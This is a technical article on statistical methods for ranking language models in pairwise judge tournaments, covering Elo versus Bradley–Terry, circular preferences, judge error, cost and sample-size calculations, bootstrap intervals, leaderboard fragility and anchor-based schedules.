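Because each update starts from the current ratings, recent matches count more than old ones. Suppose A and B both start at 1500 and each win ten of their 20 matches. If A's ten wins come first, A climbs to 1610 and then falls to 1435, while B finishes at 1565. These ratings imply that B should win 68% of the time. If A's wins come last, the final ratings are swapped. A chess player's recent losses may reflect declining form, but in a tournament between text generators the answers are already fixed, so the order in which the judge read them carries no information about which system is better.

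Zhang and colleagues saw this effect in 2023, when they compared Elo ratings with ordinary points for 12 systems. They shuffled the same 10,000 human verdicts ten times, and GPT-4's Elo rank varied from first to third. The ranking was still changing even after 100,000 comparisons.

They also estimated the size of the fluctuations when one of two systems is always better and the judge is right 70% of the time. With K at 32, the better system's rating has a standard deviation of about 39 points, however long the contest lasts. In their approximation, each new match reduces the influence of every earlier one by about 7%, so a match loses half its influence after nine more. They recommended using points, whose total does not depend on the order of the matches.

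This is compatible with Szczecinski's statement that Elo gives the same order as points in a balanced round-robin, which concerns the ratings at which the expected gains and losses from Elo's updates cancel out. With a fixed K, the actual ratings keep moving around those values. A smaller K reduces this movement but also makes the ratings slower to leave their starting point. An organiser who has all the results can avoid this compromise by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to them all at once.

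### Four rating methods compared

In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared Elo and Bradley–Terry with two other methods, Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko extends Elo by recording how uncertain each rating is, so a new system's rating moves faster than an established one's. The Markov-chain method uses imaginary walkers that move between systems. Given a match between two systems, a walker goes to the winner with a probability of, say, 80%, and the systems where the walkers spend the most time rank highest.

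The researchers used two sets of human verdicts. The first had 244,978 Chatbot Arena matches between 57 systems, each of which had played 954 to 30,416 matches. The second, called SLAM, had 2,858 matches between 11 systems. It was close to a balanced round-robin, with each system playing 501 to 529 matches.

| | Arena: order kept | SLAM: order kept | Arena: F1 | SLAM: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
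| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The "order kept" columns show how often, when one system beat a second and the second beat a third, the final ranking kept the three in that order. F1 measures predictions on the quarter of the matches that the researchers held back. It compares the number of wins a method predicted for each system with the number the system got, so Elo's F1 of 0.90 doesn't mean that it picked the winner in 90% of matches.

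On the balanced collection, the methods had nearly identical F1 scores. The rankings from Bradley–Terry, Glicko and the Markov chain had Spearman correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 with a simple ranking by win rate, compared with 0.91 for Elo. Elo's predictions also varied most with its settings, and its best K was below the usual 32. Daynauth and colleagues advise against using Elo to rank language models. They recommend Bradley–Terry for small or balanced collections and Glicko for large, uneven ones.

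The paper reports that Elo stays unstable even with 10,000 shuffles, because two such runs disagreed on the order of two systems a little over ten points apart. But averaging the ratings from 10,000 shuffles should reduce their random variation to less than a point, so the experiment probably didn't average them. An organiser who must use Elo can still benefit from averaging.

The other doubtful result is Bradley–Terry's low F1 on the Arena matches. The researchers think the model overestimated strong systems such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a proper fit makes each system's expected wins equal its actual wins on the data used for fitting. If the held-back matches were a random sample, the predicted wins for a system with so many matches should also be close to its actual wins there. The score may be low because of how the comparison handled ties, or because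 the fitting stopped too early. The low F1 is therefore weak evidence for choosing Glicko.

### Three systems that beat one another

All these methods place systems on a single scale, which can't represent some results. Suppose A beats B on 12 inputs and loses on 8, and B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Each system has 20 points from 40 matches. The fitted strengths are also equal, so the model predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although one system in each pair won 60% of their matches.

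No other ratings can fit all three results. For A to have a 60% chance against B, A's log-strength must be 0.41 above B's. B's must also be 0.41 above C's, which puts A's 0.81 above C's. But C beat A, which requires A's log-strength to be 0.41 below C's.

Such a circle may be due to chance. If all three systems are equally good and the judge never declares a tie, they will form a circle with every margin at least 12 to 8 about 3% of the time. Ten equal systems contain 120 groups of three, so chance would produce about four of these circles. If the margins were still 120 to 80 after 200 inputs, chance would be a very poor explanation.

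A judge can be consistent on every input and still produce a real circle. Given 15 inputs, for example, it might rank the systems A, B, C from best to worst on five, B, C, A on another five, perhaps requests for code, and C, A, B on the last five. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on ten of the 15 inputs. The circle comes from combining different kinds of input, and a separate ranking for each kind would be more useful than any combined one.

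The model can also fit badly when there is no circle. Suppose A beats both B and C by 11 to 9, while B beats C by 18 to 2. This could happen if B is a slightly improved version of C, so that the judge nearly always notices which is better. B has 27 points, A has 22 and C has 11, so B comes first in both points and ratings, although A beat it. The model gives A only a 41% chance against B, but A won 55% of their matches.

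### How often judges' preferences are circular

Xu and colleagues used two now outdated judges to test four groups of three systems with different gaps in quality. The table shows the share of inputs on which the averaged preferences were circular.

| Systems in the group | Circular with GPT-4-Turbo | Circular with GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 21.4% |
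| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| A close to B, B close to C | 8.5% | 20.9% |

If coin tosses decided the three comparisons among three systems, the results would form a circle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, circles were only slightly less common, and the gaps between the systems made little difference. With GPT-4-Turbo, circles were about twice as common when all three systems were close.

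Circles were more common on inputs where the order of the answers strongly affected the verdicts. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced circles on inputs where reversing the order changed none of its three preferences, so position bias can't be the only cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for detail and C to A for style.

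Almost all of these circles disappeared when the researchers averaged over inputs, because circles on single inputs mostly run in different directions and cancel out. Twenty systems form 1,140 groups of three, and the researchers found no circles among them in the overall results from GPT-4-Turbo. They found a few when they judged each match only once, in a random order.

Smaller departures from the model remained. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, took 50% of the points against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o took 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also take 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it took 72%. With 805 inputs, this difference of four percentage points could be partly due to chance.

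### Error rates

Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, tries to estimate how often a judge is wrong from the consistency of its verdicts alone. The method assumes that the texts have a true order and that the judge gets each comparison wrong with the same probability, ε. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, it is right both times with probability (1 − ε)², wrong both times with probability ε², and gives contradictory verdicts with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Li tested six language models on five kinds of text, and Claude had the best combination of low error rate and robustness to prompt changes.

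Li also argues that such rankings become less reliable as the number of texts grows. With N texts, the best one gets its correct score only if the judge is right in all 2(N − 1) comparisons, which has probability

(1 − ε)^(2(N − 1)).

With an error rate of 10%, this is 53% for four texts, 15% for ten and about 1% for 22. A ranking doesn't need exact scores, though. In Li's model, errors shrink every text's expected score by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, so the expected order is still correct. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, the best of ten texts should score 7.2 instead of 9, and the second best 5.6 instead of 7. Neighbours may change places by chance, but texts far apart in the ranking rarely will.

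Under the same assumptions, if the judge's final verdict on each pair is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, a group of three is circular with probability e(1 − e). GPT-4-Turbo's circular rates of 4.0% to 8.5% would then correspond to error rates of 4% to 9%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's to about 30% to 35%. These values are rough because real judges make more mistakes on close pairs. They also leave out any bias the judge applies consistently, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a circle.

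### Counting the circles in a tournament

An organiser can count circles without any model. For each pair, record which system won on more inputs, and let sᵢ be the number of opponents that system i beat in this way. If no pair is level, the number of circular groups of three among n systems is

T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2.

The first term counts all groups of three. In a group that isn't circular, exactly one system beats the other two, and the second term counts those groups. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use this count to calculate Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency from 1940,

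ζ = 1 − T/T_max,

where T_max is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number of systems and n(n² − 4)/24 for an even number. The coefficient is 1 when there are no circles. With many systems it is close to 0 when the results are random, because the largest possible share of circles approaches the 25% that coin tosses produce.

In the SLAM collection, Daynauth and colleagues found 19 circles among 11 systems. The maximum is 55, so ζ is 0.65. Random verdicts would have given about 41 circles. A statistical test confirmed that the verdicts weren't random, but this is a low standard, and a ranking of the 11 systems still hides a good deal of disagreement. With only about 52 matches per pair, many of the circles could come from closely matched pairs in which the weaker system happened to win more often.

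A ranking method that produces few circles won't necessarily give stable rankings. Pokharel and colleagues had three small open models rank people by their need for housing or emergency care. Llama produced the fewest circles in all four data sets. Qwen produced the most in three of them, yet its rankings were the most consistent between runs in all four. An organiser should therefore count circles and also compare rankings from separate runs.

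The researchers also report that the share of circular groups stayed about the same as the number of people grew, but fell in their simulated Bradley–Terry data. This difference is weak evidence about the judges. The smaller groups in the real data were random samples from the larger ones, and a random sample should contain the same share of circles on average. In the simulation, each new item extended the range of quality, so more of the comparisons became easy. An organiser can also use sampling to estimate the share of circles from a random selection of pairs before running a full tournament.

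### Removing inputs with many circles

If circles are a sign of unreliable verdicts, leaving out the inputs that produce most of them might improve the ranking. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) tested this in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, using 20 systems and the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations in eight categories. They added four paraphrases of each question and ran a full round-robin on each of the 400 versions, with GPT-5 and the smaller open model M-Prometheus-14B as judges. For each version they counted circles of three and four systems, excluding those made up only of ties. Versions with more circles tended to give rankings further from Chatbot Arena's.

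In each category, they then kept the half of the versions with the fewest circles. Spearman's correlation with the Arena ranking, averaged over the categories, rose from about 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as the judge and from 0.83 to 0.86 with M-Prometheus. Filtering helped in five of the eight categories with each judge, but it made the humanities ranking worse with both.

Much of the gain may have come from concentrating on a few questions. When Huang and colleagues allowed at most two versions of any question, the correlation with GPT-5 was 0.86, no better than without a filter. With M-Prometheus, some of the improvement remained. The systems are often close on inputs with many circles, so removing those inputs can change what the tournament measures. An organiser who tries this should publish the rankings with and without the filter.

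The study also checked how well the Bradley–Terry model fit the results. In the unfiltered data, it found likely problems with the fit in two of the eight categories with GPT-5 and in none with M-Prometheus. Even in the unfiltered GPT-5 data, the Bradley–Terry model predicted new matches slightly better on average than each pair's past win rate. When each pair has few matches, a slightly wrong model can still predict better than a noisy win rate.

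### Rankings that allow for circles

Organisers who don't want to rely on ratings can use either of two older methods. In the example below, A beats B by 12 to 8, B beats C by 15 to 5, and C beats A by 11 to 9, so the results form a circle with unequal margins.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Points and Bradley–Terry | B (23), A (21), C (16) |
| Copeland's rule | all level, one win each |
| Fewest reversed results | A, B, C |

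Copeland's rule shows that the results don't settle the order. It also guarantees first place to any system that beats all the others, which points and ratings don't. In the earlier example, where A narrowly beat B and C, it would put A first. Its drawback is that it ignores margins.

Lopez's method chooses the order with the fewest violations, measured as the sum of the winning margins that the order contradicts. The order A, B, C contradicts only C's win over A, for a total of 2. The order by points, B, A, C, also contradicts A's win over B, for a total of 2 + 4 = 6. The method therefore breaks the circle by overriding the result with the smallest margin. If every result is 12 to 8, however, three different orders tie for the lowest total, 4.

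Checking every order soon becomes impractical, since 22 systems can be ranked in about 10²¹ ways. A program can instead find the best order for each subset of the systems, using the best orders it has already found for smaller subsets. Twenty-two systems have about four million subsets, which an ordinary computer can handle, but each additional system doubles the number.

The extra work may not produce a better ranking. Szczecinski cites Tiwisina and Külpmann's comparison of points, Elo and a method of this kind on sports results. In German football, where every team plays every other twice, points did as well as the other methods or better. The more elaborate methods did better than points only in American football and tennis, where pairs don't meet equally often. Lopez's data were also incomplete, so his method is most useful when matches are missing.

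Whichever ranking an organiser chooses, publishing the table of all pairs lets readers find the circles. A second table, with each pair's share of the points minus the share the ratings predict, shows where one rating per system fails to describe the results. A gap of ten percentage points is well within chance with 20 inputs, but with 500 it would be more than four standard errors, and the organiser should read some of the answers to find out what one system does better against that particular opponent.

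## Counting the comparisons and choosing how many inputs

A judge has to compare every pair of systems on each new input, so a round-robin soon becomes large. Counting presentation orders, judges and repeats, n systems and m inputs require this many judgments:

m × n(n − 1)/2 × orders × judges × repeats.

The systems write only n × m answers. The table gives both counts for 750 inputs, with one judge, one order and no repeats.

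| Systems | Pairs | Answers to write | Matches to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| 10 | 45 | 7,500 | 33,750 |
| 22 | 231 | 16,500 | 173,250 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 37,500 | 918,750 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 75,000 | 3,712,500 |

Going from 50 to 100 systems doubles the number of answers and roughly quadruples the number of matches. Adding one system to n existing ones takes n × m matches, the same number as in the answers column, because the new system is compared with each existing one on each of the m inputs. A 23rd system would therefore add 16,500 matches.

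The number of judges and the number of calls per match also multiply the total. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran the tournament in the third row with five judges, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. Xu and colleagues called the judge four times per match, twice in each order, to even out random variation in its replies. With 20 systems and 805 prompts, that comes to 152,950 matches and 611,800 calls.

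### Money and hours

Language model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. Suppose the judge's instructions take 400 tokens, the input 200 and each of the two answers 700, so the judge reads 2,000 tokens per call. Suppose it also writes 500 tokens, including its verdict. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Argon at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written from 1 December 2026, so each call costs 1.8 cents.

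At this price, judging 22 systems on 750 inputs in both orders would cost $6,237. Writing the 16,500 answers would cost about $244. Judging would cost $162 for four systems and $133,650 for 100.

The estimate depends heavily on how much the judge writes, including its reasoning, which Google bills as output. If the judge used 3,000 output tokens per call instead of 500, the cost would rise from $6,237 to about $23,600. Some providers charge less for work that isn't urgent, which suits a tournament. Willison (2026) gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $8 and $40, twice that of Gemini 4 Argon, but OpenAI's *Flagship models* page lists a 40% discount for eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours.

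People take far longer. Two answers of 700 tokens each total about 1,050 words, which take about four minutes to read. At five minutes per match, one person would need more than 14,000 hours to judge 173,250 matches, or over eight years of full-time work. The crowd workers in the 2011 English–French contest cost less than two cents per judgment, about the same as the language model here, but they were comparing single sentences.

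Having people check a sample of the language model's verdicts is cheaper. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, ran a round-robin of 1,200 matches and asked three people to judge 90 of them.

### How many matches separate two systems

Suppose A would win 55% of its untied matches against B in the long run, a lead of about 35 Elo points. An organiser wants enough matches to have an 80% chance of detecting this lead, and only a 5% chance of declaring A better if the two are equal.

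If they are equal, A's share of N decisive matches (those with a winner) varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. It has a 5% chance of being more than 1.645 standard deviations too high, so the organiser sets the bar there. If A's true share is 55%, the standard deviation is √(0.55 × 0.45)/√N, or 0.497/√N. For A to clear the bar 80% of the time, 55% must lie 0.842 of these standard deviations above it. The two distances together have to fit into the gap of five percentage points:

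0.05 = (1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.497)/√N,

N = (1.241/0.05)² ≈ 617.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues get the same number. Because the gap is squared, larger gaps need far fewer matches. The last two columns add the ties the organiser should expect.

| A's share of decisive matches | Decisive matches needed | Total if 20% are ties | Total if 40% are ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 772 | 1,029 |
| 60% | 153 | 192 | 255 |
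| 65% | 67 | 84 | 112 |
| 70% | 37 | 47 | 62 |
| 75% | 23 | 29 | 39 |

A and B meet once on each input, so a test of their head-to-head results requires the same numbers of inputs as these totals. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report higher totals for a 55% share (1,012 and 1,372), but these apply to schedules with an anchor, where two systems tie on an input if they get the same verdict against the anchor.

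Ties increase the total number of matches needed only if A's share of the decisive matches stays the same. With 20% ties, a 55% share of the decisive matches gives a win rate of 54% when a tie counts as half a win. To detect a win rate of 55%, the organiser would need about 490 matches. This is fewer than without ties, because A must win 56.25% of the decisive matches to reach that rate.

The figure of 617 applies to one comparison that the organiser chose in advance. A tournament with 22 systems has 231 pairs, and if all the systems were equally good, testing each pair for a difference in either direction at the 5% level would produce about 12 false alarms. The organiser can divide the 5% by 231 to keep the chance of any false alarm in the whole table to at most 5%, but detecting a 55% share then takes about 2,060 decisive matches per pair.

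### Why more opponents can't replace inputs

A tournament provides more evidence about two systems, A and B, than their matches against each other do, because both are also compared with every other system. With 22 systems and 100 inputs, A plays 2,100 matches. But the judge reads the same answer from A in all 21 matches on an input. If that answer addresses the wrong question, A will probably lose most of those matches, and the losses will mostly repeat the same evidence.

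Statisticians measure this overlap with the design effect, which *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses to correct sample sizes:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1) × r.

k is the number of matches A plays on each input, and r is the correlation between the results of those matches. If r is 0, the matches are unrelated, and if it is 1, they all end the same way. Dividing the number of A's matches by the design effect gives the number of independent matches that would be equally informative. The table assumes an r of 0.2.

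| Systems | Inputs | Matches in the tournament | A's matches | Worth in independent matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 600 | 300 | 214 |
| 10 | 100 | 4,500 | 900 | 346 |
| 22 | 100 | 23,100 | 2,100 | 420 |
| 100 | 100 | 495,000 | 9,900 | 481 |
| 4 | 200 | 1,200 | 600 | 429 |

A's results on 100 inputs are worth at most 100/0.2 = 500 independent matches, however many opponents it meets. Comparing four systems on 200 inputs gives slightly better evidence about A than comparing 22 systems on 100 inputs, and takes about a twentieth of the judging. Adding judges or repeating verdicts is subject to the same limit, because it reduces the noise in judging A's answers but doesn't show how A would handle other inputs.

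On a fixed budget, adding systems also reduces the number of inputs you can afford. At the price above, $1,000 pays for about 27,800 matches in both orders. That covers 617 inputs with ten systems, 120 inputs with 22 systems and five inputs with 100 systems.

### Resampling the inputs

Intervals around the scores should reflect this dependence. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples from the data. For a tournament with 200 inputs, the steps are:

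1. Draw 200 inputs at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take every match on the drawn inputs, in both orders, as often as its input appears.
3. Recalculate the points or ratings of all the systems.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.

A system's interval is the middle 95% of its recalculated scores. *ActReview* (2026), which compares systems that write peer reviews, resamples inputs this way. It treats a difference of less than two percentage points as only a trend unless other evidence supports it.

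Resampling single matches instead of inputs is a mistake because it treats all the matches on an input as independent. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 200 groups of four related papers and asked each model to propose a small experiment for every group, along with the result that would prove the idea wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all six pairs of models for each group in both orders, making 2,400 judgments in all. The intervals were 11% to 27% wider when Wang and colleagues resampled inputs instead of matches.

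An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reaching the original width would take 23% to 61% more inputs. Each system played three matches per input, so this increase corresponds to an r of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, in line with the value in the table above.

The wider intervals didn't matter here because the systems were far apart. Even in the closest pair, GLM-5 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 by 93 to 46, and the four systems ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples. Counting the two presentation orders as separate matches would also have been a mistake because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it doubles the apparent sample and makes intervals about 29% too narrow.

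Inputs can also be related to one another. The five versions of each MT-Bench question that Huang, Sun and Yang used aren't independent, so an organiser should draw or leave out all five together. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* applies the same idea to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, by resampling its 14 subjects. In nearly every resample, the test was still too small to separate five or six of the nine pairs of neighbouring systems in the top ten. Open-ended tournaments with a few hundred inputs are unlikely to separate leading systems more finely.

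More inputs won't correct a judge's preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew subsets of 50 to 750 inputs from their full round-robin and compared each subset's ranking with Chatbot Arena's. With more inputs, the agreement varied less between subsets, but its average hardly changed. If the ranking from a 50-input pilot disagrees with human readers, a larger tournament with the same judge will probably show the same disagreement, measured more precisely.

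### Shared ranks

A list numbered from 1 to 22 can make every place look certain even when neighbouring systems are almost equal. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first system on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, beat the 20th only 58% of the time, a gap of about 56 Elo points, or less than three points per place. Arena didn't allow shared ranks when they wrote.

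One way to share ranks is to start each system at 1 and add one for every rival whose whole interval lies above its own. The ratings below are invented.

| | Rating | 95% interval | Rank by overlap | Rank by differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1560 | 1545–1575 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | 1550 | 1535–1565 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 1531 | 1516–1546 | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | 1505 | 1490–1520 | 3 | 4 |

C shares first place because the top of its interval just reaches the bottom of A's. D's interval overlaps with C's but not with A's or B's, so D ranks third.

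Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether two systems differ. Two intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the ratings are 3.9 standard errors apart, but if the errors are independent, a gap of 2.8 is enough for a significant difference at the 5% level. The organiser can test the difference directly by recording which system ranked higher in each resample, and counting one as clearly better if it ranked higher in at least 97.5% of them.

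If the errors were independent, A would rank above C in 99.6% of resamples and B would rank above C in 96%. Only A passes the 97.5% limit for being clearly better than C, so C ranks second. In a real tournament the errors aren't independent, because all the systems answer the same inputs, but the resamples account for this. An organiser making claims about many pairs at once should set a stricter limit.

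Another option is to publish broader groups. Ameli and colleagues cluster systems into performance tiers. These are easy to read, but a boundary can fall between two systems with no clear difference in the data.

Wang and colleagues' results support two tiers especially well. Their main ranking left out 250 of the 1,200 matches because the judge's verdicts differed between the two presentation orders or included a tie. Counting these matches as ties did not change the ranking. When the researchers instead awarded all 250 in the way most likely to upset the ranking, neighbouring systems could change places, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always stayed above the other two.

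### How few verdicts can change the leader

Another way to test a ranking is to look for the smallest set of verdicts whose removal would change the leader. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimate how much each verdict contributes to the gap between two systems. They then remove the most influential verdicts and refit the Bradley–Terry model. Every reversal they report also appears in the refitted model, but the method may miss a smaller set.

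In an early collection of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes changed which system ranked first. Both votes were losses for one version of GPT-4, against the systems ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook the leader, another version of GPT-4.

The top rank on MT-Bench was much harder to change than the one on Chatbot Arena. Six systems had answered the same 80 questions, and changing the leader required removing 40 of a language model's 2,400 verdicts, or 92 of 3,355 human ones. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's expert judges and carefully written questions explain the difference. The size of the lead probably matters as well, since they also found close scores easier to reverse, and the top two systems on Chatbot Arena were versions of the same model.

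In a complete round-robin, turning one of the leader's wins over the runner-up into a loss narrows the gap between them by two points. With 22 systems and 750 inputs, each system plays 15,750 matches, so a lead of one percentage point is worth 157.5 points, and 79 such reversals would overturn it. Those 79 matches are only 0.05% of the tournament, but more than a tenth of the 750 between the top two. Stating reversals as a percentage of all matches makes leaderboards sound more fragile than they are, because most matches don't involve the leaders.

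The removed verdicts are also the worst possible ones to lose, so they don't represent a typical accidental loss. In Chatbot Arena data, reversing 30 carefully chosen votes lowered the τ with the original ranking to about 0.985, while 30 random changes had almost no effect (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026, *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*).

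They also applied a stricter test, in which the lower system had to overtake the higher one so clearly that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. On MT-Bench, for example, seven reversed verdicts were enough to swap second and third place, but a clear swap took 33. Claims based on intervals are therefore harder to overturn than the ranking alone, but in some arenas Huang, Shen and colleagues could still make a system lose sole first place by removing a small share of the votes.

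An organiser can use this method to find the verdicts most worth reading. A leader's loss to a very weak system may reflect a judging error or a real weakness in the leader. Deleting such verdicts because they look odd would bias the ranking towards the systems that lost those matches. If the judge misapplied its instructions, the organiser should correct the prompt and judge every match again.

### When the field changes

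Standings also depend on which systems take part. In one of the earlier examples, A beat both B and C by 11 to 9, and B beat C by 18 to 2. B finished first with 27 points to A's 22. Without C, A wins by 11 to 9, although no verdict between A and B has changed.

C might be an older version of B. Each further copy of C would add about 18 points to B's total and 11 to A's, so B's developer could extend B's lead by entering more old versions. Using the Bradley–Terry model would not prevent this, because in a complete round-robin it ranks systems in the same order as points do.

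Voting theorists call the missing property independence of clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) traces it to a 1987 paper by Tideman and describes it as the requirement that adding duplicates of candidates should not change the winner. The voting method Ranked Pairs has this property. It accepts pairwise results in order of margin, largest first, and skips any that would form a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, it accepts B over C and then A over both, so A comes first with or without C.

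This guarantee covers ordinary elections, but ranking from noisy comparisons is harder. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested a range of ranking methods after adding eight copies to a field of eight, and the methods generally made larger errors in ordering the original eight.

Copies can help their developer even if the Bradley–Terry model describes the judge perfectly. Hays and colleagues compare each copy to a lottery ticket, because it gets its own random results and the developer can point to whichever copy finishes highest. If ten equally good systems compete, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters three copies of its system instead of one, it has three of the 12 entries and a 25% chance.

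The researchers simulated this with Arena's ratings from 1 January 2026, treating them as the systems' true strengths. Some systems gained seven or more places from a single copy. The gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair, where chance affects the results more. In a round-robin on fixed inputs, two copies that wrote identical answers would differ only through noise in the verdicts, so the advantage should be smaller. Some advantage remains because a language model usually writes a different answer each time.

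Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own entries before the contest. If an entry then outscores one that its developer ranked higher, the organiser lowers the first entry's score. A developer who enters two copies of a system has to pick one in advance, and a lucky result for the other no longer helps. A small tournament can get much the same protection by allowing each developer to enter only one version of each system.

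Near-duplicate inputs create a similar problem, because fifty versions of the same coding question give that question fifty times the weight of any other. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that methods from voting theory protect against duplicate candidates but not duplicate prompts. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each further comparison of similar prompts and answers counts for less. Removing near-duplicates before the tournament starts is simpler.

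To test how much one system can affect the ranking of the others, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential system, along with all its matches, from each of several data sets. On Chatbot Arena, 28 of the other systems changed places, one of them by ten places, but the overall order changed little. Kendall's τ fell by only 0.03, equivalent to reversing about 1.5% of pairs. On MT-Bench, the remaining five systems kept their order despite the loss of 30% of the matches.

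An organiser can repeat this check without new judgments by leaving out each system in turn and recalculating the ranking, then leaving out all of each developer's systems together. If first place depends on including a system that no reader would consider using, the head-to-head result between the top two is a better guide to choosing between them.

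## Ranking with fewer matches

A full round-robin of 20 systems takes 190 matches per input, many of which repeat evidence from the others. Shorter schedules leave some matches out. Researchers measure the loss either by comparing the shorter schedule's ranking with the full round-robin's under the same judge, or by comparing both with a ranking from human votes. The two measures can disagree, because a shorter schedule can produce a different ranking from the round-robin's that matches the human ranking at least as well.

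### Comparing every system with one anchor

The simplest shortcut is to choose one system as the anchor, compare it with each of the others on every input, and rank the others by their win rates against it. The anchor's own score is 100% minus the average of those win rates. With n systems, this takes n − 1 matches per input, or 2/n of the full round-robin. For 22 systems and 750 inputs, the total falls from 173,250 matches to 15,750.

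Systems A and B are never compared directly under this schedule, so an input helps to separate them only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. Suppose a judge ranks 22 answers to one input consistently, without ties. If the anchor's answer is in the middle, with ten better and eleven worse, it separates 10 × 11 = 110 of the 210 pairs among the other systems. If only two answers are better, or only two are worse, it separates 2 × 19 = 38 pairs.

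Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by using each of their 22 systems as the anchor in turn. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, a middling system. Its ranking had a τ of 0.957 with the full round-robin ranking, with 5 of the 231 pairs in the wrong order. The worst anchor was o3, the strongest system, with a τ of 0.818 and 21 pairs in the wrong order. The table gives τ for all five judges.

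| Judge | Best anchor and round-robin | Average anchor and round-robin | Worst anchor and round-robin | Average anchor and people | Round-robin and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.901 | 0.818 | 0.480 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.884 | 0.662 | 0.510 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.873 | 0.766 | 0.413 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.902 | 0.801 | 0.415 | 0.429 |
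| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.343 | 0.333 |

o3 was the worst anchor with every judge. The gap between the best and worst anchors ranges from 0.14 to 0.29 here, but the paper's summary gives a range of 0.13 to 0.19.

The evidence against weak anchors is less uniform. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked system, was a poor anchor with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge (0.827) but better than average with both GPT-OSS judges (0.922 and 0.905). A very weak anchor can still make the ranking much less accurate. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 11 older systems on AlpacaEval's prompts, using Falcon 40B as the anchor put 11 of 55 pairs in the wrong order (τ = 0.600), compared with one pair for each of the two best anchors.

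To explain these differences, Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how often a comparison was informative, meaning that two systems got different verdicts against the same anchor. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 inputs. Some of those verdicts still differed, because the five-grade scale separates a slight loss from a clear one. Including these, 45% of comparisons were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest share among the 22 anchors. Between 39% and 55% of the judging was therefore wasted. Anchors with a higher informative share also gave rankings closer to the round-robin's.

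The last two columns of the table support the shortcut. Given enough inputs, an anchor's ranking agreed with human votes almost as well, on average, as the full round-robin's did, with an eleventh of the judging. With DeepSeek-V3, the average anchor needed about 600 inputs to match the round-robin, and o3 did not match it even on all 750, where its τ against the human ranking was 0.324. A few anchors agreed with people better than the round-robin did, but the organiser cannot know in advance which ones will.

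### Choosing an anchor

The researchers recommend choosing an anchor only after asking whether the evaluation needs one:

- If there is a natural opponent, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on, compare the systems with it and draw no conclusions about the other pairs.
- With at most three systems, compare all pairs. Three systems form three pairs, so this costs no more than comparing each of them with an outside anchor.
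- With four or more systems, if only certain comparisons matter, run those and report their win rates.
- For a full ranking that has to use an anchor, pick a middling system, test it on a small sample and publish its share of informative comparisons.

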